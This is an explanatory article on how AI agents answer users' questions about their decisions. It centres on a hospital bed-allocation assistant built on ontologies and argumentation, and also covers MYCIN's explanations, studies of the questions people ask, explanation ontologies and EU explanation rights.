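# Answering users' questions about an AI agent's decisions: dialogue interfaces and ontologies

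## What an agent needs in order to answer questions about its decisions

An explainable agent is a computer program that makes decisions or takes actions and can answer people's questions about them. To answer them, it needs some record of its reasons, a description of its subject matter in terms people use, and a dialogue interface, usually a chat window or a voice channel. Researchers built medical advisers of this kind in the 1970s, and later built simulated soldiers, robots and hospital software.

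One of the hospital programs helps staff assign patients to beds. In *Explaining Semantic Reasoning using Argumentation*, Ferreira, Panisson and colleagues describe a session in which a human operator tries to put a patient, patient2, into bed 101b. The assistant replies that the plan is flawed because 101b is unsuitable for patient2. The operator asks why and gets an eight-sentence explanation. In short, the patient already in the room needs semi-intensive care, which makes the whole room semi-intensive, and patient2 needs only minimal care. The operator then tries bed 103a, learns that it is also unsuitable, asks why again, and gets another eight sentences that follow the same pattern.

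The assistant is an agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The outcome is what the agent decided, did, recommended or brought about (here, the rejection of 101b), and the explainee is the person who asks about it, in this case the operator. The assistant uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them. This one covers patients, beds, rooms and levels of care, and domain experts wrote 40 rules for it. A separate program, the reasoner, applies the rules to the facts and derives new facts, such as that a certain bed is unsuitable for a certain patient. The assistant is also a BDI agent, which means its programmers gave it explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out). The operator's second try, with 103a,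 is close to a contrastive question, which has the form "why this and not that?" The foil is the "that" in such a question, the option the explainee had in mind.

*Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation* (Engelmann, 2022) gives a legal and a practical reason for the assistant to explain its suggestions instead of assigning the beds itself. In most countries it was not yet clear who would be accountable if a fully autonomous system made a wrong allocation, so a person should make the final decision. That person may ignore a suggestion they don't understand.

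### Causes, justifications and general facts

An operator who asks "why" may want to know which facts and calculations led the assistant to reject bed 101b. An answer that reports these correctly is a faithful explanation. The operator may instead want a justification, meaning reasons why the rejection was right or permitted under the hospital's rules. Or the operator may not know that one patient's level of care sets the level for the whole room. In that case, stating this general fact about the domain would be enough, without an account of this patient or this bed.

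For bed 101b, the causes and the justification coincide because the answer gives the same rules that the reasoner applied when it rejected the bed. They can differ when the assistant recommends a bed. *MAIDS* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2023) presents the wider framework, the Multi-Agent Intentional Dialogue System, for which the hospital assistant is the test case. Its optimiser proposes beds by linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a numerical objective under constraints. In the paper's sample dialogue, a nurse allows an exception to the usual rules so that patient8 may share a room with patients of the same gender and type of care. The optimiser then proposes bed 201a.

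Suppose the operator asks why the program picked bed 201a, and the assistant answers from the ontology that the bed satisfies the nurse's conditions. This is true, and useful to anyone checking the allocation against hospital policy. But if two other beds also satisfied the conditions, the answer leaves out why the program picked 201a over them, which depended on something in the optimiser's arithmetic. The answer is still a good justification for the allocation, but it is an unfaithful explanation if the assistant offers it as the reason for the choice.

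In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) counts an answer as an explanation only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted, which rules out plausible rationalisations after the fact. The agent must therefore make its decisions by transparent methods, and Langley accepts that this excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets.

The strict line still allows justification. Langley's example is a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and who later says that saving a life took priority over traffic law. This answer defends the driving by appeal to a norm, and it is also a faithful report because that norm motivated the driver. The optimiser could meet the same standard if the reasons in the assistant's answer were the ones that distinguished 201a from the alternatives.

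### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, which researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, was one early program that could answer such questions faithfully. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, its explanations began as a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. The team noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randy Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

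MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude something about identity. If a condition in one of those rules was still open, MYCIN made it a subgoal and settled it by using further rules or asking the physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN logged this process in a "history tree", which had a node for each goal and recorded which rules had succeeded, which had failed, and why. To answer WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and to answer HOW, it moved down to the evidence for a conclusion.

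In the session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the higher goal of determining the organism's identity. When the physician asks HOW the program established the gram stain, a laboratory result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

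A separate part of MYCIN answered questions about the domain, such as whether blood is a sterile site, so the program could already give general facts as well as the causes of its conclusions. Its account of the causes was almost guaranteed to be faithful because it read them from its own log. Such a record of the facts and rules used to derive a conclusion is called a proof trace.

### Why proof traces disappointed

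Answers need to be easy to follow as well as faithful. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reviewed a decade of experience and found that reasoning traces were long and repetitive. They included internal arithmetic and reported the same deduction each time it occurred. They were also organized like the knowledge base, which users often found hard to follow, and gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview.

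Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* gives an example from a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. When asked how it had accounted for a thyroid condition, the program listed the entries it had added to and removed from its internal lists, and reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It did not plainly state that it was going to lower the dose.

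Long explanations can be trimmed, but the lack of any rationale behind the rules was a deeper fault. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, encountered this problem while trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Neither fact was in the program, so it could not give these reasons when a user asked WHY. Swartout compares the situation to a cook following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

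Sometimes there was no rationale for a decision. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a physician had asked why the program considered one hypothesis before another, a faithful answer would have been that people had entered the rules in that order.

Swartout argues that if programmers write the missing rationales by hand and attach them to the code, the text and code can then change independently, so nothing guarantees that the explanations describe what the program does. Swartout's alternative, XPLAIN, generated the advisory program automatically from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles. It recorded each step, so that justifications could draw on the reasoning that had produced the code. This approach requires somebody to write down the facts and principles first, and experts may not be able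 to supply them readily. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

A rationale can also be useful even if it is wrong. For years, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biologists have since discredited this account, but it still works as a mnemonic. A decade later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, made a weaker claim for all such material, describing it as "post-hoc design rationales" that help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

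Traces were also not tailored to the person asking. The MYCIN team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier, and the program could not use the dialogue to tell which meaning was intended. Gilbert doubted that giving the program a model of the user would help much, because a typical session reveals too little about the person to support more than a few crude stereotypes.

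Gilbert proposed that the system and the user build an explanation together through dialogue, so that the system doesn't have to get it right in one go. People who explain things to each other mostly presume that the listener knows enough, and fill in the gaps when the listener objects or looks lost. A program could do the same if the user could interrupt, say what was puzzling, and ask again. Gilbert based this argument on how people talk and offered no measurements of users to support it.

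The hospital assistant shares some faults of earlier systems. Its eight-sentence answer is a proof trace in English and doesn't explain why a patient who needs little care should stay out of a semi-intensive room. Its additions to MYCIN are mostly in the dialogue, where the operator can ask questions in ordinary words, propose another bed, and challenge the reply.

### Four functions of an explainable agent

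By the 2010s, interest had shifted from programs that give advice to agents that act on their own for long periods. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) imagine a military robot being debriefed after a mission. They say it should be able to explain its planning choices, report what it did, account for any departure from the plan, and do all this in terms people find familiar. Langley's later paper names four functions that an agent must perform internally to give such answers.

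The agent must consider and evaluate alternatives while it is deciding, and store a record of this process that includes the options it rejected and why. It must index the record so that it can find the relevant part later. When a user asks a question, the agent must turn the question into cues for retrieving that part. It must then communicate what it retrieved in an understandable form, with no more detail than the question calls for.

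Each function depends on the ones before it, as the bed assistant shows. The reasoner's trace for 101b covers one bed and one patient, which is enough to answer "why is this bed unsuitable?" To answer "why 201a and not 103a?", the assistant would need the optimiser's scores for both beds. If nobody stored those scores, a fluent answer would still lack them. The assistant could run the optimiser again, but patients may have moved in the meantime, and the new run would then explain a different decision. Communication can also fail on its own, as in the eight-sentence answer, which was probably longer than the operator needed.

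Langley presents the four functions as open research problems, so they are better read as a checklist than as a tested design. The 2017 paper warns that an agent could have every ability listed there and still explain itself badly.

### One question, from the operator's words to the reply

Engelmann's thesis describes the hospital system in enough detail to trace the operator's question about bed 101b through it. The question goes first to Dialogflow, a Google service for building chatbots. Dialogflow assigns it to a user intent, one of the request categories that the developers defined in advance (unrelated to a BDI agent's intentions), and picks out the details, here the bed and the patient. A connecting program, Dial4JaCa, converts the result into a new belief that the agents can perceive. Each user has a communication agent, and the operator's passes the request to the assistant.

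The assistant asks an ontology agent, which sends the reasoner a formal query to check whether 101b is unsuitable for patient2. The reasoner returns a proof trace containing the rules it applied and the facts it applied them to. Another connecting program, Onto4JaCa, translates the rules into argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of reasoning that have premises and a conclusion and allow for exceptions. The assistant fills in these patterns with the facts of the case and links them into a chain of arguments, which concludes that 101b is unsuitable for patient2.

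The communication agent then uses a stored sentence template to put each link into words, and sends the text back through Dial4JaCa and Dialogflow to the operator's screen. It can also hold a profile of its user, so that a specialist gets less explanatory detail than a newcomer. This partly addresses the complaint that traces were not adapted to the person asking, although Gilbert had doubts about this sort of coarse user model.

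Different kinds of mistakes can enter at several of these steps. If Dialogflow picks the wrong user intent, the operator gets a well-founded answer to a question they didn't ask. If a template words a rule badly, the operator reads a misleading sentence even though the proof behind it is correct. The operator's second "Why?", after the rejection of 103a, mentions neither a bed nor a patient, so the system has to carry both over from the previous turn. If the operator understands the reply but disputes it, the agents suspend the main conversation to argue about the ontology, then resume it. The nurse's exception for patient8, which led to bed 201a, came out of such a discussion.

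## Finding out which questions people will ask

The hospital assistant can recognise only the questions its developers thought of, because they had to define its user intents in advance. Its records are limited in the same way, since developers are unlikely to save data such as the optimiser's scores unless they expect questions about them. Developers therefore need a list of likely questions before they decide what the agent will log.

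Developers can list the questions people are likely to ask by interviewing future users, or people who work closely with them. They can also read the logs of an existing system, or show people the agent at work and write down what they ask. Or they can start from a question bank, a list of typical questions that researchers have collected. Logs record what people asked, but users may have stopped asking questions the old system never answered. Interviews can uncover those questions, though people may not think to ask for a kind of answer they have never seen a computer give.

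### A question bank for explainable AI

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built their question bank by reviewing existing methods for explaining machine-learning models, grouping them by the form of explanation a user would see, and working out which questions each method could answer. Their wording drew on an earlier list by Lim and Dey, who had crowdsourced questions about software that responds to its user's surroundings.

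This gave nine categories, six of them about the system's reasoning. A *how* question is about the overall logic, such as "How do you choose beds?" *Why* and *why not* questions are about a single outcome. A *what if* question is about the result of a change, such as "What if patient2 needed semi-intensive care?" A *how to be that* question is about the smallest change that would give a different outcome, such as what would have to change for patient2 to go into 101b. A *how to still be this* question is about the largest change that would leave the outcome the same. The other three categories are the data the system learned from, its output (including what a user can do with it) and its performance.

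The researchers put the categories on cards for interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Before seeing the cards, the designers listed questions their users asked or might ask. The interviews produced 170 questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The researchers dropped 22 of the others as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into new forms, such as how the system changes over time, what a term means, and what happened to other users. Excluding the product-specific questions, about one in six fell outside the categories derived from the algorithms.

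The designers often ranked *why* and *why not* at the top, and said these questions came up after something surprising. One designer, who worked on a sales inventory tool, complained about LIME, a program that lists the features that contributed most to a prediction. LIME might list boot cut as the reason a garment won't sell, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

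*What if* and the two *how to be* categories ranked low, and the designers recalled users asking only three such questions. But several designers saw a use for these questions when they looked at the cards. One imagined supply-chain managers changing a recommendation to see the effect on cost. A low count in interviews may mean that users don't know they could ask.

The bank is also a limited guide to what users want because the designers spoke for users and all worked for one company. It is still an easy place to start, since a team can go through the categories with its own users and cross out what doesn't apply. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this into a full procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated it on a tool that predicts adverse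 events in healthcare.

### What people ask robots

The question bank assumes a system that makes predictions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 participants online to find out what people ask a machine that acts. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each scenario, they wrote questions for the robot and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer them.

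The researchers discarded 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, and kept 1,893. The first author sorted these into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first author on 79%, which is reasonable given that the questions are often ambiguous.

| Category | Share of questions | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
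| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How did you know | 6.4% | "How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat?" |
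| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Only about a tenth of the questions were *why* questions, and 28% of those included a foil. Participants also rated *why* questions less important than most others, at 3.58 on average. They rated questions about potential issues most important, at 4.01, although these were among the rarer questions. The gap is modest, and no category averaged below 3.5.

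An agent may still need to answer *why* questions despite these figures. Most of the videos showed the robot doing its job, and only a few of the written reports included a failure such as a broken plate. If *why* questions follow surprises, as the IBM designers said, uneventful footage would prompt few of them and make them seem unimportant. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos of robots making errors, which would test this. Participants also saw each task only once. After a month with the same robot, they might ask less about its abilities and more about departures from its routine.

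People's questions depended heavily on how they had learned what the robot did. Details of its actions accounted for 36% of questions after the written reports and 16% after the videos, which had already shown most of those details. Reading a list of bed allocations at the start of a shift is closer to reading a written report, so nurses will probably ask the hospital assistant many simple factual questions.

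People with little experience of robots asked about details of what the robot did in 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for more experienced people. The experienced group asked more about potential issues and how the robot decided. That group had only 24 members, so these differences are rough estimates.

The questions people ask can depend on the setting. Wachowiak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Raza and colleagues gathered 179 questions that visitors asked a robot at a university open day. These were either conversation openers like "How are you?" or questions about the university, general facts and the robot itself. A hospital team would do better to gather questions on a ward than to copy the proportions from either study.

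### Why an agent gets different questions from a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns one input to a category, for example by marking a loan application as approved or rejected. A user can ask why it chose that category, what would have changed the result, what data the developers trained it on and how often it is wrong, and the question bank covers all of these questions.

An agent acts over time, and its surroundings change as it acts, so people ask what it did, in what order, what it checked and what it will do next. One participant asked a robot, "Did you power off the washing machine?" To answer that, the robot needs a record of its actions, and perhaps of the machine's state when the robot left the room. No method for explaining a model's prediction can answer the question.

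Wachowiak and colleagues describe what a robot would need to answer each category of question. Questions about abilities require a list of what the robot can do, or a model that predicts it. Questions about how well a task went require information about the robot's usual performance and what the user expected. Questions about the surroundings require observations made during the task, and the robot may have to go and look. A language model that has to answer without this information may make something up.

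The bed assistant receives both sorts of question. When it judges whether bed 101b is suitable for patient2, it works much like a two-category classifier. But it also proposes allocations for several patients, and staff can change its rules as it works, so an operator may want to know when an allocation changed, who allowed it and what will happen to the next patient.

### Matching a question to a kind of answer

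Once a team has its questions, it must decide what would answer each one. Liao and colleagues offer a starting point by matching questions to explanations. A list of the features that contributed to a prediction answers *why*. A similar case with a different outcome can answer *why not* and *how to be that*. A display of how the prediction changes with one feature answers *what if*.

The asker's purpose also matters. One IBM designer worked on a tool that warns supply-chain managers about late deliveries. A manager can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call, so a useful answer tells the manager which kind of problem it is.

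Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, put this kind of mapping into machine-readable form. Their ontology describes explanations themselves, where the hospital's describes patients and beds. A later paper, also called *Explanation Ontology*, expands it and divides it into three overlapping parts:

- The user part covers the person, their characteristics, their situation and their question.
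- The system part covers the recommendation, the task and method that produced it, the knowledge behind it and the record it concerns, such as a patient's.
- The interface part covers what passes between the two on screen, including the question, the explanation, its purpose and the form in which the user prefers it.

The ontology defines fifteen types of explanation, nine of them from the 2020 version. Contrastive explanations compare the outcome with an alternative. Counterfactual explanations give the outcome for different inputs, and simulation-based ones describe what would happen if a recommendation were followed. Case-based explanations cite similar past cases, statistical ones cite numerical evidence, and scientific ones cite studies. Contextual explanations describe circumstances beyond the direct inputs, everyday ones draw on what the user already knows about the world, and trace-based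 ones list the steps the system took. The six later types cover the data, the rationale for a decision, safety and performance, fairness, impact on people, and who is responsible.

Each type of explanation has sufficiency conditions, which state what an explanation must contain to belong to that type. For example, a contrastive explanation needs a recommendation, the facts that led to it, an alternative recommendation and the facts that would have led to the alternative. A developer describes an explanation and its parts in the ontology's terms, and a reasoner infers its type. In the paper's food example, a user asks why they should eat spiced cauliflower soup and is told that cauliflower is in season. The reasoner labels this explanation contextual because the ontology treats a season as part of a food's environment.

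The developers tested the ontology with competency questions, which an ontology should be able to answer if it is fit for its purpose. For example, a designer might ask which AI models can produce a trace-based explanation, and the ontology returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees. Another designer, whose system ranks medications by comparing them, might ask what kind of explanation the system can offer, and the ontology returns a contrastive explanation. The developers wrote these questions themselves and showed them to two system designers from their own lab, so the test shows that the ontology can return sensible answers but gives little evidence of whether outside teams would find it useful.

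The labels also show only that an explanation has the right components, and it may still be false or irrelevant. For example, the conditions for a fairness explanation mention a statement of consequences and a dataset, and a system could supply both for a biased decision. In another of the paper's examples, the reasoner labels an explanation contextual because some patients had filled in a questionnaire, which the ontology counts as part of their environment.

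### Sorting questions by purpose

Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, start from the reason for asking. Their Intent Fulfilment Framework calls this reason an "intent", which is broader than the user intent that a chatbot assigns to a single message. It has five intents:

- effectiveness: finding out how well the system performs
- actionability: finding out what to do about an output, perhaps to change it
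- compliance: checking the system against laws, ethical standards or other principles
- transparency: understanding how the system reaches its decisions
- debugging: finding its faults and limits.

For each intent, the framework lists questions, the part of the system they concern (such as the model, the data or the output) and the types of explanation that could answer them. Where several types fit, the people adapting the framework pick one to recommend and link the others to it as follow-ups. A follow-up can complement the first explanation, replace it or validate it. In the sample conversation, the chatbot gives a loan applicant a list of changes that would alter the decision. The applicant then asks for validation, and the chatbot shows similar applications.

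This is useful for the bed assistant because people can ask the same question for different reasons. An operator who needs a bed within ten minutes might ask "Why is 101b unsuitable?", but so might an auditor who wants to see the policy behind the refusal or a developer who suspects a faulty rule. The proof trace might suit the developer, but the name of a suitable bed would help the operator more.

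Wijekoon and colleagues drafted the framework from earlier research and revised it in workshops with two industry partners, one working on fall detection and the other on finding fractures in X-rays. They don't consider it finished. Three researchers who had applied for loans themselves chose the questions for the loan chatbot that the team later tried on users. This method is quick, but it may miss questions that applicants outside a computing department would ask.

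### Six questions about one bed

After the nurse allowed an exception, the optimiser proposed putting patient8 in bed 201a. The table matches six possible questions about this proposal to types from the Explanation Ontology. The questions are illustrative, modelled on the question bank and the robot data.

| Question | Type of answer | Data the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why is 201a allowed for patient8? | Trace-based | The proof trace, including the nurse's exception |
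| Why 201a and not 103a? | Contrastive | The optimiser's constraints and its scores for both beds, saved when it ran |
| Would patient8 still get 201a without the exception? | Counterfactual | A saved copy of the ward's data, and a way to rerun the optimiser with one fact changed |
| Why do the usual rules restrict who shares a room? | Everyday, or scientific if studies support the rule | The reason for the rule, written down by hospital experts, and any studies |
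| How do you know what care patient8 needs? | Data | The source of the entry, who made it and when |
| What happens if someone needs intensive care tonight? | Simulation-based | Current occupancy, and a way to run the optimiser on an imagined admission |

The assistant's reasoner already produces most of the information needed for the first answer. Saving scores and ward data would provide much of what is needed for the second and third with little extra work, as long as someone decides to save them before the optimiser runs. The fourth may be the hardest because, as Clancey found, experts often can't give the reasons behind their rules.

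Some questions don't fit naturally into any of the table's fifteen types of explanation. The answer to "When did patient8 move into 201a?", for example, is a time from a log. Questions about simple facts like this were the largest category in the robot data. A team that planned only for types of explanation could build an assistant that explains its reasoning well but can't tell a nurse what happened overnight.

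### What affected people have a legal right to ask

So far, the person asking has been a member of staff. In the European Union, the law gives certain rights to the person the decision affects, who in a hospital would usually be the patient.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people can ask for meaningful information about decisions that an organisation makes about them solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The information must cover the logic involved and the likely consequences. In February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells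 people how far different data would have changed the result, might suffice.

This right would often not cover the bed assistant, because a person makes the final decision. It might if staff approved whatever the optimiser proposed. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the same court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. The affected person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations, and here that would be the hospital.

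However, the right applies only under narrow conditions. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, excluding systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes access to essential services, so a program that helps decide who is admitted to hospital might qualify, but one that chooses a room for a patient who has already been admitted is less likely to. Even where the right applies, its wording doesn't clearly entitle a patient to know why they got room 201a instead of 103a.

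Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although other parts of the Act have been postponed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it.

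The postponed sections of the EU AI Act contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If a patient invokes Article 86 in December 2026, the hospital can reply that the classification the article depends on won't apply for another year. It is unclear who would win that argument. The hospital might also lack the information it needs to answer the patient. The deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that a hospital relies on instructions that the system's provider must supply under Article 13. That duty is also postponed.

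## Connecting the agent to an ontology and turning its proofs into answers

The developers of the bed assistant kept the hospital's rules in an ontology, outside the agents' code. The agents access the ontology through Onto4JaCa. Ferreira and colleagues presented their method for turning the reasoner's proof traces into English at a conference in July 2022. Engelmann's thesis lists all the rules.

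### Writing down the domain

The developers wrote the bed ontology in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL is based on description logics, a family of formal logics that define exactly what follows from a set of statements. An OWL ontology contains classes (kinds of things, such as patients and bedrooms), relations (a bed is in a bedroom) and individuals (patient2, bed 101b). The bed ontology has 95 classes, 89 relations and 81 individuals. Its first version was in Portuguese, for use in Brazilian hospitals.

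For if-then rules, the developers used SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues (2004), in *SWRL*, proposed as an addition to OWL. A SWRL rule has a list of premises, an arrow and a conclusion, and a question mark in front of a word makes it a variable. This is the rule for mismatched care, with the variables renamed to make it easier to read:

```
Patient(?p), Hospital_Bed(?b), is-care(?p, ?need),
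bed-is-care(?b, ?level), DifferentFrom(?need, ?level)
    -> is-unsuitable-for(?b, ?p)
```

In words, a bed is unsuitable for a patient if the patient needs one level of care and the bed has another.

Most of the 40 rules are simpler. Of these, 27 copy information about a patient to the room and its beds. They cover nine characteristics: type of care, gender, age group, medical speciality, isolation, expected length of stay, type of attendance, how the patient came to the hospital, and whether the patient has just given birth. For each characteristic, one rule copies the value from the patient to the bed, a second from the bed to the room, and a third from the room to every bed in it.

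Only gender, age group, speciality and care have a rule that makes a bed unsuitable when it doesn't match the patient. Another rule makes a bed suitable when all four match. The other eight rules handle tasks such as sorting patients by age into children, teenagers and adults.

The 40 rules have a gap. The ontology defines isolation as meaning that a patient cannot share a room, and the rules copy the isolation value to every bed in the room. But no rule makes those beds unsuitable for anyone else, so a reasoner with only these rules could not use one patient's need for isolation as a reason to reject the next bed. A nurse could notice this by reading the rules, which would be much harder if they were scattered through program code.

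It is unclear how much hospital staff shaped the rules. Ferreira and colleagues credit the rules to experts, while Engelmann says the researchers created the underlying scenario.

### Asking for the proof as well as the answer

The agents run on JaCaMo, a platform for programs made up of several agents. JaCaMo agents use outside services through artifacts, software objects that offer them operations. The Onto4JaCa artifact uses the OWL API, a Java library for reading and editing ontologies, and Openllet, an open-source reasoner. An earlier artifact by Freitas and colleagues let agents query an ontology but returned no explanation. Onto4JaCa adds a `getExplanation` operation.

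To check the operator's plan, the agent passes `getExplanation` the relation "is-unsuitable-for" and the pair it wants to check, 101b and patient2. The reasoner finds that the relation holds. The artifact then returns the rules that led to this result, the facts about individuals, and information about classes. For 101b, the trace has four rules and eleven facts:

- patient1 and patient2 are patients (two facts)
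- 101a and 101b are hospital beds, and 101 is a bedroom (three facts)
- 101a and 101b are both in bedroom 101 (two facts)
- patient1 occupies 101a
- patient1 needs semi-intensive care, and patient2 needs minimal care (two facts)
- minimal, semi-intensive and intensive care are all different from one another.

These fifteen statements are a minimal set, because the conclusion would no longer follow from them if any one were missing. Koopmann's *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies* calls such a set a "justification", a technical term that does not mean a defense of a decision. A program can find a minimal set with any reasoner by removing statements one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. A faster method splits the ontology in half and discards one half if the other is enough to derive the conclusion.

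Koopmann points out that a minimal set shows which statements are responsible for a conclusion, but not how they lead to it. The published trace for 101b has this limitation. For example, it lists the rule that makes 101b unsuitable before the rule that gives 101b its level of care, although the level-of-care rule has to be applied first. The agent must therefore put the steps in order before it can explain them.

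### The full derivation for bed 101b

Onto4JaCa first translates every statement into Jason, the language in which the developers programmed the agents. The fact that 101b is in bedroom 101 becomes `is_in("101b","101")`. The rule for mismatched care becomes an argumentation scheme, again with the variables renamed:

```
defeasible_rule(is_unsuitable_for(Bed, Pat),
    [patient(Pat), hospital_Bed(Bed), is_care(Pat, Need),
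     bed_is_care(Bed, Level), differentFrom(Need, Level)])[as(as4ub)]
```

The conclusion now comes first, and the premises follow in square brackets. Capitalized words are variables, and the tag `as4ub` is the scheme's name. "Defeasible" means other information can defeat the conclusion, which SWRL does not allow.

An operation called `unifyRule` then matches the variables in each rule to the facts. This produces four arguments, each of which depends on the conclusion of the one before:

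| Step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to bed | patient1 needs semi-intensive care and occupies 101a | 101a is a semi-intensive bed |
| Bed to room | 101a is semi-intensive and is in room 101 | Room 101 is semi-intensive |
| Room to neighbouring bed | Room 101 is semi-intensive and 101b is in it | 101b is a semi-intensive bed |
| Mismatch of care | patient2 needs minimal care, 101b is semi-intensive, and these levels differ | 101b is unsuitable for patient2 |

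The agent could send this chain to another agent as it stands, but a human operator needs sentences. Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues, in *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the code that writes them. Each scheme has its own template, a sentence with gaps for the variables. One piece of code goes through the chain and, for each argument, calls the template that matches its scheme. The template joins its fixed words to the names in the argument, and the first piece of code strings the results together. With its wording smoothed out, the answer for 101b reads:

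> Patient1 needs semi-intensive care and occupies bed 101a, so 101a is a semi-intensive bed. Bed 101a is in room 101, so room 101 is a semi-intensive room. Bed 101b is also in room 101, so 101b is a semi-intensive bed too. Patient2 needs minimal care, which is different from semi-intensive care, so 101b is unsuitable for patient2.

The original is clumsy, with two sentences for each step and phrases like "of care semi-Intensive-Care". But every sentence corresponds to a premise or conclusion in the proof, so the program has little opportunity to add anything that isn't in the proof.

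The program can still introduce mistakes when it translates the facts. In OWL, if minimal care differs from semi-intensive care, the reverse is automatically true, but a Jason fact holds only in the order in which it is written. The published translation lists each pair of care levels once, and calls the relation `isDifferentFrom` where the rule has `differentFrom`. The code that matches rules to facts therefore has to check both orders and treat the two names as the same relation. If it checked only one order, the assistant might explain why a minimal-care patient can't have a semi-intensive bed but fail to explain the opposite case.

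### Missing facts and different names

In OWL, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every possible situation that fits the statements in the ontology. If nobody has entered patient2's level of care, patient2 needs semi-intensive care in some of those situations and not in others. The reasoner therefore can't conclude either that 101b has the right level of care for patient2 or that it has the wrong one. A program that uses an ordinary database, by contrast, usually assumes that an allocation doesn't exist if it isn't in the table.

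This is why the ontology needs a separate relation for unsuitability. If the assistant checked only whether a bed was suitable and the reasoner found no proof, the assistant might tell the operator "no" when it should say "I can't tell".

The suitability rule requires a bed to have a gender, an age group, a speciality and a level of care, and the copying rules take these values from the patients in the room. If the room is empty and nobody has entered the values by hand, the reasoner can prove neither that the bed is suitable nor that it is unsuitable. An assistant that took the missing proof to mean that the bed is unsuitable would reject these beds, although they are the easiest to fill.

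Jason lets programmers write one condition for "the bed is not suitable" and another for "the agent has no information that the bed is suitable". The sentence templates must preserve this difference, or the operator will not see it.

OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing, which is why the trace for 101b includes the fact that the three levels of care are different. Without that fact, the reasoner could not infer that "minimal" and "semi-intensive" are different levels, so the rule for mismatched care would not apply. The assistant would then raise no objection to putting patient2 in 101b, which would look like approval to the operator.

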